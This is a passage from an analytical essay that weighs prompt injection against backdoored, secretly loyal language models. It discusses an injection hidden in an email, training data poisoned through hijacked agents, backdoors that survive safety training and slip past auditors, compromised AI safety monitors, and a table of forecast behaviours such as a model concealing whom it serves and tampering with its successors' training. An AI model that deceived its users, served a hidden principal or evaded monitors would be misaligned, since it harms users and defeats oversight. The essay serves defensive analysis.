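| A model decides for itself when and how to serve its principal, and conceals this | Forecast |
| A simple trait passes to another model through harmless-looking data | Demonstrated for models with the same base |
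| A loyal model tampers with its successors' training | Forecast (Forethought) |

### Why injection may remain the bigger problem

Far more people can attempt an injection than a backdoor. A criminal who wants the office manager's contracts can put an injection in an email to her. Banerjee and Aarne name states, insiders, terrorist groups and AI systems with harmful goals of their own as the main suspects for an attack on a model's integrity. They leave out ordinary criminals, because ransomware and data theft pay better and take less skill. They consider one way criminals could profit, which is to buy shares and then bias the models that financial firms use for analysis towards those shares. They judge it unattractive, because the criminals couldn't predict how far the models would influence trading and regulators might notice the trades.

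Injections also affect products people use today, and the attack on Cline's users appears to have begun with one. But there is no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously releasing a backdoored language model.

Backdoors may not overtake prompt injection as the more serious problem. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and OpenAI both doubt that anyone can fully fix prompt injection. If some attacks always get through, the damage will depend on how many agents people use and what those agents can do.

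As models gain autonomy, they become more attractive targets for both attacks, since an agent may be able to move money or change a power company's settings. Greater autonomy makes the future more dangerous, but it is a reason to rank backdoors as the more serious problem only if their damage grows faster than the damage from injections.

A backdoor in a popular model reaches more people than a prompt injection, but this reason for considering backdoors more serious has a similar weakness, because one hostile email can also go to many inboxes. And a developer who discovers the backdoor can withdraw a hosted model from all customers at once, whereas an injection attacker can rewrite the text and try again.

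Prompt injection could also be used to plant a backdoor. If an AI company lets agents collect and prepare its training data, an outsider who hijacks one of them might get poisoned data past the company's other defences. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this from start to finish. If it happened, the most damaging backdoor might begin with an ordinary web page, which would make it harder to say which attack is worse.

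### Who has to commit first

Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the poisoner must commit to an attack before the developer inspects the data and the model, whereas an injection attacker can study the finished product first.

The advantage of choosing second can be put in symbols. Let $s(a,d)$ be the chance that attack $a$ succeeds against defence $d$. If both sides choose as well as they can, and the second can see what the first has chosen, the attacker's chance of success is

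$$\max_a \min_d s(a,d) \quad \text{for poisoning}$$

and

$$\min_d \max_a s(a,d) \quad \text{for injection.}$$

If both sides choose as well as they can from the same options, an attacker who chooses before the defender can never succeed more often than one who chooses after her. Suppose there are two hostile texts and two filters, each filter catches a different text, and the defender can run only one filter. An injection attacker sees which filter she is running and always succeeds by sending the text it misses. A poisoner must choose his text before she chooses a filter, so she can pick the one that catches it, and he always fails.

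The defender in this example knows more than a real one would. A real defender doesn't know which of trillions of tokens a poisoner wrote, or whether there was a poisoner at all. If the defender in the example had to choose a filter without knowing which text the poisoner had used, and each side chose at random, the poisoner would succeed half the time. He would still do worse than the injection attacker, but by much less.

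Inspection also has to work. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which poisoned data got past an AI reviewer that knew exactly what the attack was meant to do. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker who knows which audits a developer will use can keep adjusting the attack until the model passes. An insider can often do this, but an outsider who posts web pages hardly can, because he never sees the developer's private tests. Anthropic's argument therefore applies much better to the outsider.

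The attacker has to act first, which does give the defender time. A developer who keeps the data and checkpoints from a 2026 training run can examine them with methods invented in 2028, and the attacker can't go back and improve the poisoned data. But those methods may come too late if somebody has already activated the backdoor.

Anthropic adds that an attacker's backdoor must survive later training, and that earlier researchers found code backdoors and safety bypasses harder to plant than backdoors that make a model output gibberish. Hu and colleagues have since overcome this obstacle in small models.

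### Other advantages for the defender

Banerjee co-wrote one of the strongest warnings about secret loyalties, but his later post also argues that defenders have five structural advantages.

1. Developers can plant loyalties in their own test models and look for signs that would reveal a real one.
2. An attacker who uses an AI researcher to plant the loyalty has to tell it what to do, so a developer can monitor what people ask such systems.
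3. A single attacker probably can't reach every AI company. A customer could give the same task to models from several companies and look for discrepancies.
4. A company that traces a loyalty to an insider can dismiss him and train the model again.
5. There are only so many likely principals. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of hostile states, and 500 to 2,000 more if every insider with access to training is a suspect.

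Banerjee offers these as reasons why secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model accidentally acquires harmful goals during training. They don't show that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than injections. Banerjee also doubts that comparing companies' models will always be possible, because he thinks one company is more likely than not to pull well ahead of the others.

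The short list of principals may help less than it seems. In the experiment by Lamerton and Roger, auditors did better when they knew which politician the model favoured, but they still missed the loyalty most of the time. Testing many candidates would also produce false alarms. If a test wrongly reported a loyalty for 1 percent of candidates, an auditor who tested 2,000 would expect about 20 false alarms for a clean model.

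*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that an attacker has to get into the training process from outside, through systems that the developer controls. The developer can require several people to approve each change, and later search access logs, data records and differences between checkpoints. In one earlier exercise, auditors identified a model's hidden objective after finding the training data used to plant it.

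A loyal model may also need to recognise its principal so that it can take new instructions when the principal's wishes change. An auditor could exploit this by impersonating the principal and watching how the model responds. The attacker also has to train the loyalty precisely, because a model that learns a slightly different goal may act against the attacker as well as its users.

According to the post, the principal can also help the model with money, legal protection and authority over staff, which an accidentally harmful model wouldn't have. A principal who runs the AI company may control the people who would investigate.

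### Do the warnings run ahead of the evidence?

Kevin Kirkwood, who heads information security at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro in response to Microsoft's work on Lazarus that being wary of backdoors is valid but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He considered "sleeper agent" a cinematic name for a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a product they install and is already familiar to security teams. He agreed that the research warranted preparation.

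He was equally sceptical of using AI agents to audit models, and objected that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs to support doing so across a large company. The paper by Zeng and colleagues does report detection rates, but for edits the researchers made themselves. As Kirkwood said, catching experimental changes doesn't show that a scanner will catch an attacker who designs around it. This criticism also makes claims about defence less certain, so it is no reason to think backdoors are a minor problem.

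Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* presents a different doubt about what the Sleeper Agents experiment proved. If developers deliberately trained a model to treat every nationality fairly except Italians, further training on fairness to other nationalities wouldn't necessarily remove the exception, because the model would have learned that Italians were a separate case. By this reasoning, it is unsurprising that a model trained to misbehave on prompts set in 2024 kept doing so after safety training that used only prompts set in 2023.

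The argument weakens the experiment as evidence that models will become deceptive on their own, but it doesn't make the backdoor less useful to an attacker. If planted exceptions predictably survive training on other cases, attackers can rely on them. It is still uncertain whether attackers can plant such exceptions in the models people use, and whether they will want to.

### Permissions matter in both cases

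Gabrielle Hempel, a security strategist who also works at Exabeam, told ITPro that hidden behaviour is only part of the concern and that people are increasingly giving models "the authority to act on our behalf". On this view, where a bad instruction comes from matters less than what the agent can do with it. If the office manager's assistant can't send files outside the firm, neither the stranger's paragraph nor the phrase about the Tuesday agenda can make it send the contracts out.

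Banerjee and Aarne reach a similar position through AI control, a field that studies how to use a model safely when nobody can be sure it is trustworthy. Its methods include giving the model narrow tasks, running it in an isolated environment and constantly monitoring what it does. These methods suit an organisation that can't inspect the weights, and they don't require anyone to decide first which attack is more serious.

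However, restrictions can only block actions that the agent doesn't need for its work. A coding agent has to write code, so permissions alone can't stop it from writing a subtly flawed program. An AI adviser with no tools can still recommend a policy that helps its principal. Injections can bias advice too, but they have to reach the model's context each time, whereas a secretly loyal model could bias its advice in every conversation.

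Monitoring covers part of this gap. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* argues that robust monitoring can restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. But many monitors are AI models, and an attacker who can alter one model at a company may also be able to alter the monitor. Researchers have already planted a backdoor in a safety classifier. The agenda therefore recommends that governments get their monitoring and testing tools from a different source than the models those tools check.

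### What the ranking depends on

Part of the dispute is about whether to give more weight to frequent losses or to rare disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 injections succeed each year and each costs its victim $50,000, for a total of $500 million. Suppose also that a backdoor in a major coding agent would cost $100 billion. The expected yearly losses are equal when the chance $p$ of such a disaster in a given year satisfies

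$$p \times \$100 \text{ billion} = \$500 \text{ million},$$

which gives $p = 0.5$ percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 2 percent would rank backdoors first, and someone who thinks it is 0.1 percent would rank injections first.

Nobody can estimate $p$ that precisely. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the attackers have to break into the company, learn its filters, poison the training data, get the backdoor through testing, keep the flaws unnoticed for months and then exploit them. If each of these six steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, a single attempt would succeed with probability

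$$(1/2)^6 \approx 1.6 \text{ percent}.$$

If each had a one-in-three chance, the probability would be about 0.14 percent. With one attempt a year, that modest difference in the estimated chance would reverse the ranking.

People who rank backdoors first may also be thinking about future harm. Davidson's worst case begins when AI systems match human experts at AI research, and Banerjee and Aarne's scenario is set in 2028. Both forecasts are compatible with injection causing more harm today. Anyone who expects companies to automate AI research soon has a reason to act before the first confirmed case, because by then a loyal model might be helping to train and test its successors. There is less reason to fear a loyalty passing from one model to the next if you expect the research to stay largely in human hands.

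The answer also depends on the organisation. The office manager's firm receives emails from strangers every day, any of which could contain a prompt injection, and an intelligence service able to alter a leading model is unlikely to do so for her contracts. The firm could still suffer if the service altered the model for some other reason, but the firm could do little to prevent that. A defence ministry has adversaries with the money and motive to alter a model, and a backdoor could make one of its drones fail to engage a marked target. An AI company can investigate an alteration that its customers would never see.
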